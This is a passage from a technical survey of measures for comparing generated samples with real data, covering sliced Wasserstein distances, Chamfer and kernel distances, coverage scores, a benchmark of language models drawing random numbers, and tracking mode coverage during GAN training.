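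Another problem with the energy score is that a few badly built molecules can have enormous energies and dominate it. Schopmans, von Klitzing and Friederich (2026), in *Efficient Training of Boltzmann Generators Using Off-Policy Log-Dispersion Regularization*, therefore compute it only after resampling the model's output with importance weights, which favour configurations the model generates too rarely. After resampling, all their models' energies were close to the target, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

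### Averaging over random directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance does not require the evaluator to pick a meaningful quantity. It takes its summaries from random directions:

1. Draw a random direction ω, a vector of length 1.
2. Project every real and generated point onto it, which gives one number per point.
3. Sort both lists and compute the one-dimensional distance between them.
4. Repeat for many directions and average.

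For W1 this is simply the mean over directions. In general, writing P_ω and Q_ω for the projected distributions,

SW_p(P, Q) = (average over ω of W_p(P_ω, Q_ω)^p)^(1/p).

Sorting the projections of two 10,000-point samples onto 1,000 directions takes about 3 × 10⁸ comparisons, whereas an exact matching of the samples takes on the order of 10¹² steps. The resulting sliced distance is a lower bound on the full distance, because projection never stretches distances. Bischoff and colleagues point out that it does not approach the full distance even with unlimited points and directions.

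The sampling floor falls because every projection is one-dimensional. The table applies two summaries to the four models from the 1,000-dimensional example, with 10,000 points a side:

| Spread of the model's output | Full EMD | EMD between distances from the centre | Sliced EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the mean) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 to 35.3 | 15.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 37.7 to 40.5 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
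| 1 (perfect) | 41.4 to 44.7 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

Both summaries rank the models correctly. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu et al., 2019) proves a related result. For Gaussians that differ only in their means, the number of samples needed to estimate the sliced W2 to a given accuracy grows polynomially with the dimension, which is not true of the ordinary W2.

Random projections give a much weaker signal. If a model shifts the whole distribution by β along one axis e, the shift along a projection direction ω is β|e·ω|, and in d dimensions a random direction has |e·ω| of about 0.8/√d on average. In 1,000 dimensions, a shift of 1 therefore adds only about 0.025 to the sliced distance. Deshpande and colleagues used gradient descent to move one Gaussian onto another. With random directions the mean moved very slowly, even with unlimited samples, while a single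 projection along the right axis was enough for fast convergence.

With 50 directions, the estimate of a shift along one axis varies by about 11% from one random draw of directions to the next, and with 1,000 it varies by about 2%, so evaluators should use the same directions for every model they compare.

In the 100-dimensional example with ten modes in a row, dropping the last mode gives a sliced EMD of 0.08, against a chance level of about 0.045. This relative rise is much larger than the full EMD's 3%, but it doesn't make detection much more certain, because most of the sliced chance level comes from random mode counts, which vary a lot between runs.

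Some differences almost vanish under random projection. Suppose each of 1,000 coordinates in the data is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model generates a standard Gaussian instead. No real point looks like a generated one, and the population EMD is about 20. But a random projection sums many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the projections of both distributions look Gaussian in nearly every direction. The sliced EMD is about 0.0004, far below the floor of 0.018.

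Deshpande and colleagues propose using the worst direction instead of the average one. Their max-sliced distance is

max-SW₂(P, Q) = the maximum, over all directions ω, of W₂(P_ω, Q_ω).

In the example with coordinates of ±1, projecting onto any single coordinate gives an EMD of 0.54. There is no easy general way to find the direction that maximises the EMD. When Deshpande and colleagues train GANs, they approximate it with the direction that a second network uses to separate real features from generated ones.

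Taking the maximum over directions also brings back some of the sampling floor. With 10,000 points a side in 1,000 dimensions, the means of two samples from the same Gaussian lie about 0.45 apart. The maximum includes the direction that joins them, so even a perfect model has a max-sliced score of at least about 0.45, not far from the 0.54 above. An evaluator can avoid this by searching for the direction on one half of the points and measuring the distance along it on the other half. The floor is then 0.026, as for any fixed direction.

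### An EMD between class proportions

When the modes are known, the evaluator can assign every real and generated sample to a class or cluster and compare the two lists of proportions. This is still a transport problem, but it has one row and one column per class, however many samples there are.

For example, suppose a dataset has four classes, and two models both fail to generate lorries:

| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Lorries |
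|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 55% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Let the ground distance be 1 between the two animals and 1 between the two vehicles, but 5 between an animal and a vehicle. To match the real data, 10% of model B's output has to move from cars to lorries, so its EMD is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. For model A, 5% of the output has to move from cats to dogs and 10% from cats to lorries, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 0.55. The dual form shows that no transport plan gives model A a smaller total. The function with values 0 for cats, 1 for dogs, 4 for cars and 5 for lorries has slope at most 1, and its means on the real data and on model A are 1.60 and 1.05, which differ by 0.55.

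Setting the distance between every pair of classes to 1 makes the EMD equal the total variation, which is 0.15 for model A and 0.10 for model B. Equal distances are better when a missing class matters whether or not a similar class replaces it.

The floor now depends on the number of classes instead of the number of coordinates. For K equally common classes at distance 1 from each other, two samples of n points from the true distribution score about 0.56 √((K − 1)/n). With 10,000 points in each sample, the floor is about 0.017 for 10 classes and 0.18 for 1,000.

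Even the second figure is usable. The chance level hardly varies between runs, so a score of about 0.27, which a model that missed 200 of the 1,000 classes would get, is a clear rise. The feature-based scores that Bischoff and colleagues tested on ImageNet could not distinguish about that many missing classes from none.

The method depends on a reliable classifier, as the handwritten 1s in the clothing experiment showed. It also ignores differences between samples within a class, so a model that repeats a single picture for each class, in the right proportions, scores as well as a perfect model.

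### A rare molecular state

Samples can still be too small after each data point is reduced to two numbers. Schopmans and colleagues raise this objection to a common way of evaluating Boltzmann generators, models that draw molecular configurations with the probabilities they have at a given temperature. Alanine dipeptide, a standard test molecule, has 22 atoms, but two twist angles along its backbone describe most of its changes of shape. Many papers report a W2 between real and generated angles, typically from 10,000 samples and in some recent work from up to 250,000.

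Schopmans and colleagues plotted the two angles for 10,000, 250,000 and 10 million samples from the same reference simulation, and the plots differed drastically. One region is a high-energy state that the molecule seldom visits and that a collapsed model is likely to miss. With 10,000 samples, too few points fall in this state to resolve it.

A rough calculation shows why detecting a missing rare state can take a large sample. Suppose the state holds 0.1% of the mass and lies 2 radians from the rest. A model that misses it has a W2 of at least 2 × √0.001, or about 0.063. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten points from the state, and two samples from the true distribution typically differ by three or four such points, which alone gives a W2 of about 0.04. With 10 million samples, that contribution falls to about 0.007.

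Matching 10 million points takes too much computation, especially for longer molecules with more angles, so Schopmans and colleagues use histograms. They sort 10 million real and 10 million generated samples into 100 × 100 bins over the two angles, then compute the KL divergence of the real histogram from the generated one. They do the same for the two slowest collective motions of the molecule.

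The KL divergence between binned samples also has a chance level, roughly the number of occupied bins divided by the number of samples. This level is at most about 0.001 with 10 million samples, but with 10,000 the score would be useless. The reported value also depends on how the software handles bins that contain real samples but no generated ones, which would otherwise make the divergence infinite.

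Large samples require a fast model. Schopmans and colleagues' main model generates about 280 million configurations an hour, so 10 million take about two minutes. They also timed a continuous normalising flow at about 7,300 an hour, which would take about 57 days to generate 10 million.

An EMD can also be computed between histograms. With 100 × 100 bins, the transport problem has at most 10,000 points on each side, however many samples fill the bins. Histograms are impractical for many angles at once, whether they are compared by EMD or KL divergence. Alanine hexapeptide has ten of these angles, which would need 10²⁰ bins. Schopmans and colleagues average the KL divergence over its five pairs of angles, which ignores how one pair varies with another.

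### Testing whether language models can sample

Some outputs are already single numbers. In UnpredictaBench, for example, Abaskohi and colleagues ask language models for random draws and score them partly with the permutation-corrected EMD. The tasks cover 40 distributions. A task may name the distribution, describe a situation that implies it, show a program with random output, or ask for a random shuffle of a short list.

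Their main score comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions, whereas the EMD is the area between them. A model passes a task if the test does not reject its 100 answers at a p-value threshold of 0.0001. This standard is lenient because a model with 100 answers fails only if the gap exceeds about 22 percentage points, so one that never generated a mode holding a fifth of the data would usually pass.

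Even so, the best model tested, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, passed only 32.6% of the tasks, while an ordinary random number generator passed all of them. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. Model size did not reliably predict the pass rate, since Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, passed 17.7%. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. With only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8%, which shows that one or two plausible answers reveal little about a distribution.

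Eighty of the tasks combine several distributions, often into separate modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models passed none of these, and GPT-5.4 passed 7.5%, compared with 18.9% of the single-distribution tasks. Nemotron did better on the mixtures, passing 42.5% of them and 33.7% of the single-distribution tasks. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that mixtures spread over a wider range, so a model with varied answers can pass without getting each mode right.

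The EMD z-scores mostly agree with the pass rates. On the programming tasks, however, Ministral-3-3B had a much better average z-score than Nemotron (1.6 against 5.9) but passed fewer tasks (21% against 28%). The two measures can disagree because the average z-score depends on how large the errors are, while the pass rate depends only on how many tasks meet the threshold.

Asking Nemotron for ten values at a time raised its pass rate on the text and programming tasks by 17 points to 52%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the pass rate from 34% to 5%.

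For the shuffling tasks, Abaskohi and colleagues reduce each shuffled list to the rank of its first element. A model that picked the first element at random and left the others in their original order would pass, although for a list of five it would produce only 5 of the 120 possible orders. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of these tasks.

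## Measures that separate sample quality from coverage

In the three-point examples of the first section, a missing mode, an outlier and a shift all gave an EMD of 3, so the score alone did not show what was wrong. The table adds a model with the wrong proportions, which also scores 3. The last two columns give the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other sample.

| Fault | Real points | Generated points | EMD | Generated to nearest real | Real to nearest generated |
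|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mode | 0, 1, 10 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unrealistic sample | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong proportions | 0, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything shifted | 0, 1, 10 | 3, 4, 13 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The individual distances in the transport plan supply part of the missing information. But in each of the first three rows, the plan matches one real point to a generated point 9 units away, and that distance does not show which of the two is out of place. The nearest-neighbour columns distinguish these rows.

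### Splitting the EMD in two

Both columns come from relaxing the transport problem. A valid plan must send out all the generated mass and give every real point a mass of 1/n. Without the second requirement, the optimal plan sends each generated point to its nearest real point, which gives the fifth column. Dropping only the first requirement gives the sixth. Removing a constraint can't raise the minimum cost, so both averages are lower bounds on the EMD.

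Together they make up the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare three-dimensional shapes. *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2023) describes it as a faster proxy for the EMD, with a weighted version known as the relaxed EMD. *Approximate Algorithms for Chamfer Distance Under Translation* (2026) notes that the two distances agree if every point has a different nearest neighbour, because the nearest-neighbour assignment is then a valid matching.

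Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, use the relaxation to split the EMD exactly. Their fidelity cost is the average distance from generated points to the nearest real ones, and their diversity cost is the rest of the EMD. They divide each by κ, the average distance between two real points, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

fidelity = exp(−fidelity cost / κ), diversity = exp(−diversity cost / κ).

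The product of the two scores is exp(−EMD/κ). The model that missed the 10 has a κ of 4.44, a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of exp(−3/4.44), or 0.51. The diversity part of the EMD is also 3 for the model with wrong proportions, so this split does not distinguish a missing mode from an underweighted one.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues built several synthetic sets of school mathematics problems, each more varied than the last. The more varied sets had higher diversity scores and similar fidelity scores, and language models fine-tuned on them solved more held-out problems. For text with natural topics, Wang and colleagues first summarise each dataset by a few weighted cluster centres, which also makes the transport problem small.

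### Fréchet and kernel distances

The Fréchet distance behind FID compares only two means μ and two covariance matrices Σ:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it can be zero for a model that has lost half its modes. Suppose the data have eight equal, tight modes evenly spaced around a circle of radius r, and the model generates only every second one. Both distributions have their mean at the centre and a variance of r²/2 in every direction, so the Fréchet distance is 0. The EMD is 0.38r, because half the mass has to move to a neighbouring mode.

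In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) describe FID as sensitive to mode dropping and criticize it only for being a single number. FID also depends on sample size. Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet photographs against statistics from the whole training set and got an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 photographs and 0.85 for 50,000.

Kernel distances replace the ground distance with a similarity k(x, y) that falls as points move apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

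MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are real points and y and y′ are generated ones. With a suitable kernel it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Ravuri, Rey and colleagues, in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, note two practical differences from rival scores. It has unbiased estimators, so a perfect model averages zero at any sample size, but the cost of computing it grows as n².

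The kernel's width limits how much a distant mode can add. Take k = exp(−|x − y|) and the model that generates {0, 1, 1}:

| Missing real point at | EMD | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.22 |

Once the missing data is more than a few kernel widths from the generated samples, the MMD depends on how much is missing but not on how far away it is. This suits an evaluator who cares equally about every mode, but not one who wants a distance in the units of the data.

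### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Sajjadi and colleagues split the comparison of model and data into precision, the part of the model's output that the data distribution could have produced, and recall, the part of the data that the model could have produced. Their method gives a curve of trade-offs between the two. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (2024) shows that most later measures estimate only the two ends of this curve. At the recall end, a mode counts as covered if the model can produce it at all, even once in a million samples.

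The usual estimator of precision and recall, published by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues in 2019, draws a ball around every real and generated point, with a radius equal to the distance to that point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own sample. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one real point's ball, and recall is the share of real points that fall inside at least one generated point's ball.

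Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that precision and recall were only 0.68 and 0.67 when both samples came from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. Unrealistic samples can also raise recall, because the nearest-neighbour ball around an isolated sample is large and can contain many real samples. Adding a face generator's worst samples to the rest of its output raised recall by more than 11%, and doing the same for a bedroom generator raised it by more than 15%.

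Two proposed replacements, density and coverage, use only the balls around real points. Density counts how many of these balls contain each generated point, averages the counts and divides by k. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated point.

Coverage has a known value for a perfect model, whatever the dimension. Take one real point and sort all the other points, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball is empty of generated points only if the k nearest are all real. With equally large samples from the same distribution, each of those is real about half the time, so

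expected coverage ≈ 1 − 1/2^k.

When the real and generated distributions are identical, the expected density is 1 and the expected coverage is 0.97, with k = 5 nearest neighbours and 10,000 points in each sample. The expected EMD between finite samples depends on the data distribution, so it needs a baseline computed between two sets of real data.

By the same argument, a mode that holds a share p of the data and receives a share q of the generated points has a coverage of about 1 − (p/(p + q))^k. With k = 5, coverage is 0.87 for a mode that gets half its proper share and 0.38 for one that gets a tenth, so it falls clearly only when a mode is badly underweighted. Recall falls even later. When Naeem and colleagues gradually moved the output of a ten-mode model into one mode, recall hardly fell until that mode held 90% of the samples, whereas coverage declined steadily.

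Density has no upper limit, so a poor model can score higher than a good one. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 had a density of 2.28, while three much better generators had densities of 0.64 to 0.66. Capping the size of the balls and the contribution of each sample lowered the GAN's score to 0.01 and the others' scores to between 0.34 and 0.39.

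*Position* tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on simple artificial cases, and every pair failed many of them. Some failures come from the balls, and others from measures that lack clear upper and lower limits. The paper recommends checking which failures could occur in the data at hand, since real data can combine several.

Ravuri and colleagues reweight real test points instead of using balls. They start with equal weights and change them as little as possible until the weighted average of the points' features matches the average over the model's output. Points from a mode that the model never generates should end up with a weight near zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight of the ten classes removed, and measured the error in the class weights on a scale where 0 is perfect and equal weights score 0.74. Recall scored 0.61, coverage 0.48 and the best version of their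 method 0.27.

### The case for one-sided Chamfer distances

Vashist and colleagues argue that ball-based measures are unreliable because the balls include too much empty space. Their counterexample has five real points at the corners of a regular pentagon of radius 1. The six generated points are the centre and the corners of a second pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees and 1.118 times as large. No generated point coincides with a real one.

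With k = 1, each real ball has a radius of 1.18. The generated point at the centre is 1 unit from every real point, so it lies in all five balls, and each outer generated point lies in two. Precision, recall and coverage are all 1.00, and density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.50. The two sets also have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

One proposal is to report the two halves of the Chamfer distance separately. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from generated points to their nearest real points, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from real points to their nearest generated points. Both can average over several nearest neighbours instead of one. For the pentagons, Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.72 and Chamfer-Coverage is 0.66. The EMD also separates the two sets here, at 0.72.

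To test the measures on images, they used real ImageNet photographs in place of a model's output, so sample quality was always perfect. They compared 50,000 of these with a reference set of 10,000, using Inception features and three nearest neighbours:

| "Generated" set | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes, equally common | 0.76 | 0.757 | 0.711 | 11.21 | 10.09 |
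| 500 classes | 7.80 | 0.754 | 0.558 | 11.19 | 11.23 |
| 250 classes | 17.66 | 0.748 | 0.454 | 11.20 | 12.11 |
| 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.752 | 0.362 | 11.15 | 12.99 |
| 1,000 classes, 100 of them hold 50% | 7.72 | 0.763 | 0.712 | 11.21 | 10.26 |
| 1,000 classes, 100 of them hold 90% | 26.64 | 0.768 | 0.740 | 11.23 | 11.14 |
| 20,000 different images, copied | 1.82 | 0.757 | 0.492 | 11.22 | 10.23 |
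| 10,000 different images, five copies each | 3.47 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 11.26 | 10.53 |

When classes disappear, the Chamfer distances behave as intended. Fidelity stays flat because every image is still real, and Chamfer-Coverage gets worse. But losing 900 of the 1,000 classes raises Chamfer-Coverage by only 29%, because most of its value of 10.09 is the level expected by chance.

Reweighting is harder to detect with these measures. Recall should fall as the output concentrates in 100 classes, but it rises from 0.711 to 0.740. Chamfer-Coverage rises, as it should, but only slightly at first. When those 100 classes hold half the output, 40% of the mass is in the wrong classes, and Chamfer-Coverage has risen by 1.7% while FID has risen tenfold. With unlimited samples, both Chamfer distances would be zero for any model that reaches every mode and generates nothing outside them, even if its proportions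 were wrong. The EMD would still be positive, because it includes the distance the misplaced mass must move.

The duplication test shows a flaw in recall. If each generated image appears five times, the three nearest neighbours of every generated point are its own copies, so its ball has radius zero and recall is exactly 0.

In another test, they kept all the classes and increased the set of real images from 10,000 to 50,000. Chamfer-Coverage fell from 10.57 to 9.56 while recall stayed near 0.5, which they count against recall. But both sets come from the same distribution, so a score meant to describe a model should not improve here. Chamfer-Coverage fell because its sampling floor drops as the sample grows. If the reference and the larger sets shared no images, the fall corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of about 16 under the formula of Genans and Wintenberger. Chamfer scores, like the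 EMD, are therefore comparable only at equal sample sizes.

They object to the EMD for two reasons. First, it is a single symmetric number, although it can be split into two parts, one of which is Chamfer-Fidelity. Second, they call an exact solution infeasible for their benchmark of 100,000 samples. Approximate solvers such as hierarchical refinement can handle that many samples, but nearest-neighbour searches take far less computation. With 100,000 points a side on one GPU, and features already extracted, the Chamfer distances took 4.2 seconds, FID 26 seconds, and precision and recall 52 seconds. With 10,000 a side, the times were 1.0, 8.4 and 1.7 seconds.

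The Chamfer distances separated trained generators that FID did not. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, had similar FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but the GAN was worse on both Chamfer-Fidelity (76.2 against 58.0) and Chamfer-Coverage (62.6 against 53.9). These Chamfer distances use features from DINOv2, a newer image network, and are multiplied by 100. Another generator, JiT-H, was fine-tuned to lower FID directly and to generate in one step instead of 99. Its FID fell from 1.65 to 0.39, but its Chamfer-Fidelity worsened from 56.6 to 61.7 and its Chamfer-Coverage from 52.7 to 54.5. The benchmark doesn't score real images against real images, so it ranks the models without showing how far the best ones are from perfect.

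### CADMA's capacity matching

*CADMA* addresses the weakness with proportions by letting each generated point cover only one real point. It draws a ball around each real point, usually out to the 70th nearest real neighbour, and caps the radius at the average over all the points. It then pairs as many real points as possible with generated points inside their balls, using each point at most once. For n points a side, the scores are:

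- capacity-aware coverage: the number of pairs, divided by n
- dropping: ordinary coverage minus capacity-aware coverage
- collapse: the number of generated points that lie in some real ball but have no partner, divided by n

Suppose ten real points are split evenly between two modes, the ball around each real point covers that point's mode, and a model puts eight points in the first mode and two in the second. Every ball contains a generated point, so ordinary coverage is 1. Only five pairs are possible in the first mode and two in the second, so capacity-aware coverage is 0.7, and dropping and collapse are both 0.3. If the model puts all ten points in the first mode, capacity-aware coverage and collapse are both 0.5, and dropping is 0 because the second mode is completely uncovered.

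The pairing is a transport problem with a different cost, which is 0 for matching a real point with a generated point inside its ball and 1 for any other match. The average cost of the minimum-cost one-to-one matching equals 1 minus the capacity-aware coverage. This average lies between 0 and 1 and, like total variation, does not depend on how far away a missing mode is.

The main test uses a mixture of seven equal Gaussian modes. The generated points move gradually from six modes into the seventh, so the correct coverage falls in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. This line is 1 minus the total variation between the true and generated mode proportions, which an evaluator could compute by counting if the modes were known. The table gives the average distance from the correct line, for this test and for a similar one on CIFAR-10 images, where nine classes shrink into the tenth:

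| Measure | Seven Gaussian modes | CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.239 |
| Clipped coverage | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.019 | 0.039 |

Clipped coverage comes close, and it did slightly better when outliers replaced the missing Gaussian samples (0.020 against 0.023). *CADMA*'s advantage lies more in its two extra scores, for dropping and collapse. Its ImageNet experiments include DiT-XL/2 with and without strong guidance, which pushes each image towards its requested class. Guidance raised capacity-aware coverage from 0.786 to 0.826 and lowered dropping from 0.087 to 0.035, but it also raised collapse from 0.042 to 0.145, which a coverage score alone would have missed.

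Measuring distances takes most of the computing time. With 50,000 points in each sample, the whole procedure took 193 seconds, of which matching and scoring took less than 2. Matching is fast because each real point has only a few dozen possible partners, whereas the EMD has to consider every pair. The two samples need to be the same size, and a small k lowers the coverage score even when the two distributions match.

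### The mean-output model again

None of these measures is safe from the high-dimensional reversal by design. Take the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with 10,000 points a side, and compare a perfect model with one that always outputs the mean:

| Measure | Perfect model | Always the mean | Ranks them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | at least 41.4 | 31.6 | no |
| Chamfer-Fidelity | 41.4 | 29 | no |
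| Chamfer-Coverage | 41.4 | 31.6 | no |
| Density (k = 5) | 1 | 2,000 | no |
| Coverage (k = 5) | 0.97 | 1 | no |
| Capacity-aware coverage (k = 70) | at most 1 | 1 | no |
| Recall (k = 5) | well above 0 | 0 | yes |
| Fréchet distance | about 50 | 1,000 | yes |
| Kernel distance (Sinkhorn divergence, unlimited ε) | 0.004 | 9.3 | yes |

The mean is closer to each real point than that point's nearest real neighbours are, so it lies inside every real ball, like the centre of the pentagon. Chamfer-Coverage fails because k-medians clustering minimises exactly this quantity, so the blurred cluster centres of Stanczuk and colleagues would score better than real images.

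Real image features are a less extreme case, with an intrinsic dimension of 16 to 20. At that dimension, a point's nearest neighbours among 10,000 are closer to it than the mean is, so the reversal should not occur. With 10,000 points, the reversal starts at around 50 dimensions, as it does for the EMD, and the same check on real data detects it.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on the question as well as on the data. The dimensions below are intrinsic dimensions, and the limits are rough.

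| Question | When the EMD is the better choice | When another measure is |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the model from the data, in the data's own units? | 1 to 3 dimensions and at least 1,000 points a side, reported next to the real-against-real value | Above about 10 dimensions: EMDs between one-dimensional summaries |
| Do the model and the data differ at all? | Up to about 10,000 points a side, with a permutation test | Larger samples, where repeated matching takes too long: a kernel distance with the same test |
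| Are the modes in the right proportions? | 1 to 3 dimensions, or between class proportions if the modes are known | About 20 dimensions, unknown modes and 10,000 or more points a side: capacity-aware coverage |
| Which real examples does the model miss? | Samples small enough for an exact matching, and modes far apart compared with their width | 100,000 or more points: Chamfer-Coverage point by point, or coverage for each class |
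| Are the samples realistic? | Not on its own, because missing modes also raise it | Any sample size, up to about 20 dimensions: Chamfer-Fidelity or clipped density |
| Has the model lost variety within its modes? | 1 to 3 dimensions | Above about 50 dimensions with 10,000 points: a kernel distance or recall |
| Which of two image generators is better overall? | Rarely, because the chance level hides small differences | 50,000 or more images: FID together with a separate coverage measure |

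## Following coverage during a training run

The scores so far mostly describe a finished model. By scoring every checkpoint, a version of the model saved at intervals during training, developers can see when modes appear and whether the model later loses them. This seems to need no extra work in a Wasserstein GAN, because the critic network already estimates the EMD to train the generator.

### The critic's loss as a running estimate

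The critic plays the part of f in the dual form. In the original recipe of Arjovsky and colleagues, each round of training has three steps:

1. The critic adjusts its weights to raise its mean output on 64 real images minus its mean output on 64 generated ones.
2. The program clips every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits the critic's slope. It then repeats both steps, five times in all.
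3. The generator updates once, to reduce the difference in means.

The difference in means, which is the negative of the critic's loss, estimates the EMD. If the critic were the best function its slope limit allows, the difference would equal the EMD times that limit.

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this estimate while training on small photographs of bedrooms. With two different generators, the curve fell as the pictures improved. In a third run, where they set the learning rate too high, neither the curve nor the pictures changed. The matching curve for an ordinary GAN, an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, often stayed near its maximum of log 2 or rose, even when the pictures were improving. They concluded that developers no longer had to inspect samples to tell whether training was working. They also saw from the curve that with some optimiser settings the loss rose sharply just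 as the samples got worse, so they changed the optimiser.

They also argued that a fully trained critic makes mode collapse impossible. A generator collapses by concentrating its samples on the points that a fixed critic rates highest, and a critic kept fully trained would lower its rating of those points. They saw no collapse in their experiments, but in practice the critic gets only a few updates per round. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that the Wasserstein objective neither removes mode collapse nor guarantees that the critic has found the best function.

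### Why the curve is not the distance

Clipping limits the critic's slope but does not hold it constant, so the estimate can rise even as the model improves. For example, if the EMD falls from 45 to 25 while the critic's slope doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the estimate rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on critic slopes that differ from 1, which later became standard. The loss still converged towards a minimum on bedroom photographs. But in the same paper, when large networks were trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the estimates on training and validation digits diverged. The critic had learned to recognise the training digits, so the estimate on them rose while the estimate on unseen digits fell. By then neither estimate was a reliable guide to sample quality, although the falling one could be mistaken for progress.

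Stanczuk and colleagues compared the penalised critic's estimates with exact distances during training. On a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, the true EMD at the end was 6.92 times the estimate, even after they corrected for the critic's slope. If that factor were constant, the estimate could still be used to follow a run, because it would fall whenever the true distance fell. On face photographs, the loss did not decrease as the faces got better, which is a more serious problem. They attribute this to the loss reflecting how well the generator does against its current critic, while both networks improve together.

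A more accurate critic doesn't solve the problem. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, found a method that estimated the distance between samples more accurately but did not generate the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues later reproduced this result, getting blurry faces.

Critics can train a generator despite these errors. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) tested critics on pairs of distributions with known distances. Most would push the samples in at least roughly the true direction. The benchmark did not test the critics inside a GAN, and its constructed pairs may not resemble those in real training.

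So the loss curve is useful as a warning. A loss that explodes or swings widely points to unstable training, and a flat loss is a reason to look at samples. *On the Use of WGANs for Super-Resolution in Dark-Matter Simulations* (2025) plots loss curves to help others reproduce the training, but does not use them to choose a model or decide when to stop.

### Training a separate critic for evaluation

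Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, trained a second critic, which the generator never learns from, to separate generated images from validation images. They used the same architecture and clipping for every evaluation to keep the unknown scaling factor about the same. This let them compare generators trained by different methods, including methods that have no critic.

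They tested it on generators of three depths trained by maximum likelihood on face photographs. The critic's estimated distance to the validation images was smallest for the deepest generator, in agreement with the likelihoods. The same critic gave a much smaller distance to the training images than to the test images, a sign that the generators had overfitted.

Generators trained as Wasserstein GANs gave real faces a lower probability density than a uniform distribution would, because they had concentrated their output on a surface with almost no volume. The critic did not detect this serious fault, and an exact EMD might not have either, since a thin surface can pass close to all the data.

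An independent critic can overfit, so *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) monitors the gap between the critic's results on training and test data. *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) trains the independent critic separately on the generator's training images and on held-out images, then compares the two distances. This is a fairer test of memorisation than applying a critic trained on validation images to the training set.

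Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, used an independent critic to compare four kinds of GAN on three image datasets, with 27 combinations of settings for each kind. On face photographs, they also computed a diversity score from the similarity between pairs of generated images and compared it with the score of 0.621 for real test images.

One kind of GAN collapsed under two of its settings. The independent critic's estimate of the distance was large for both, and the diversity score dropped sharply. Under other settings, a Wasserstein GAN produced images that did not look like faces. The estimated distance was large for these too, but their diversity score was higher than that of real photographs. Only the diversity score distinguished collapse from a failure to learn faces.

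### A protocol for any model

Diffusion models and some other generators have no critic, and training a new one for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Instead, one can compute a sample EMD directly, under the same conditions throughout the run.

1. Before training, set aside n real points as the reference set. Fix the feature space, the ground distance and the solver with its settings.
2. Score about 20 fresh real samples of n points against the reference set. Their average is the floor, and their standard deviation shows how much a perfect model's score would vary.
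3. At each checkpoint, generate n new samples with the same sampling settings, and compute the EMD to the reference set.
4. Log the share of samples in each mode beside the EMD. If the modes are unknown, log a coverage score.
5. Every few checkpoints, also score the samples against n training points, to detect copying.
6. Repeat the run with at least three random seeds and plot each one separately, because an average can hide one collapsed run among several good ones.

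Larger samples lower the floor but require more computation. If an exact solver takes one second for 2,000 points a side, scoring 100 checkpoints takes under two minutes at that size but about three and a half hours at 10,000. Developers who pick the checkpoint with the lowest score should report its score on an unused reference set, since the lowest of 100 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

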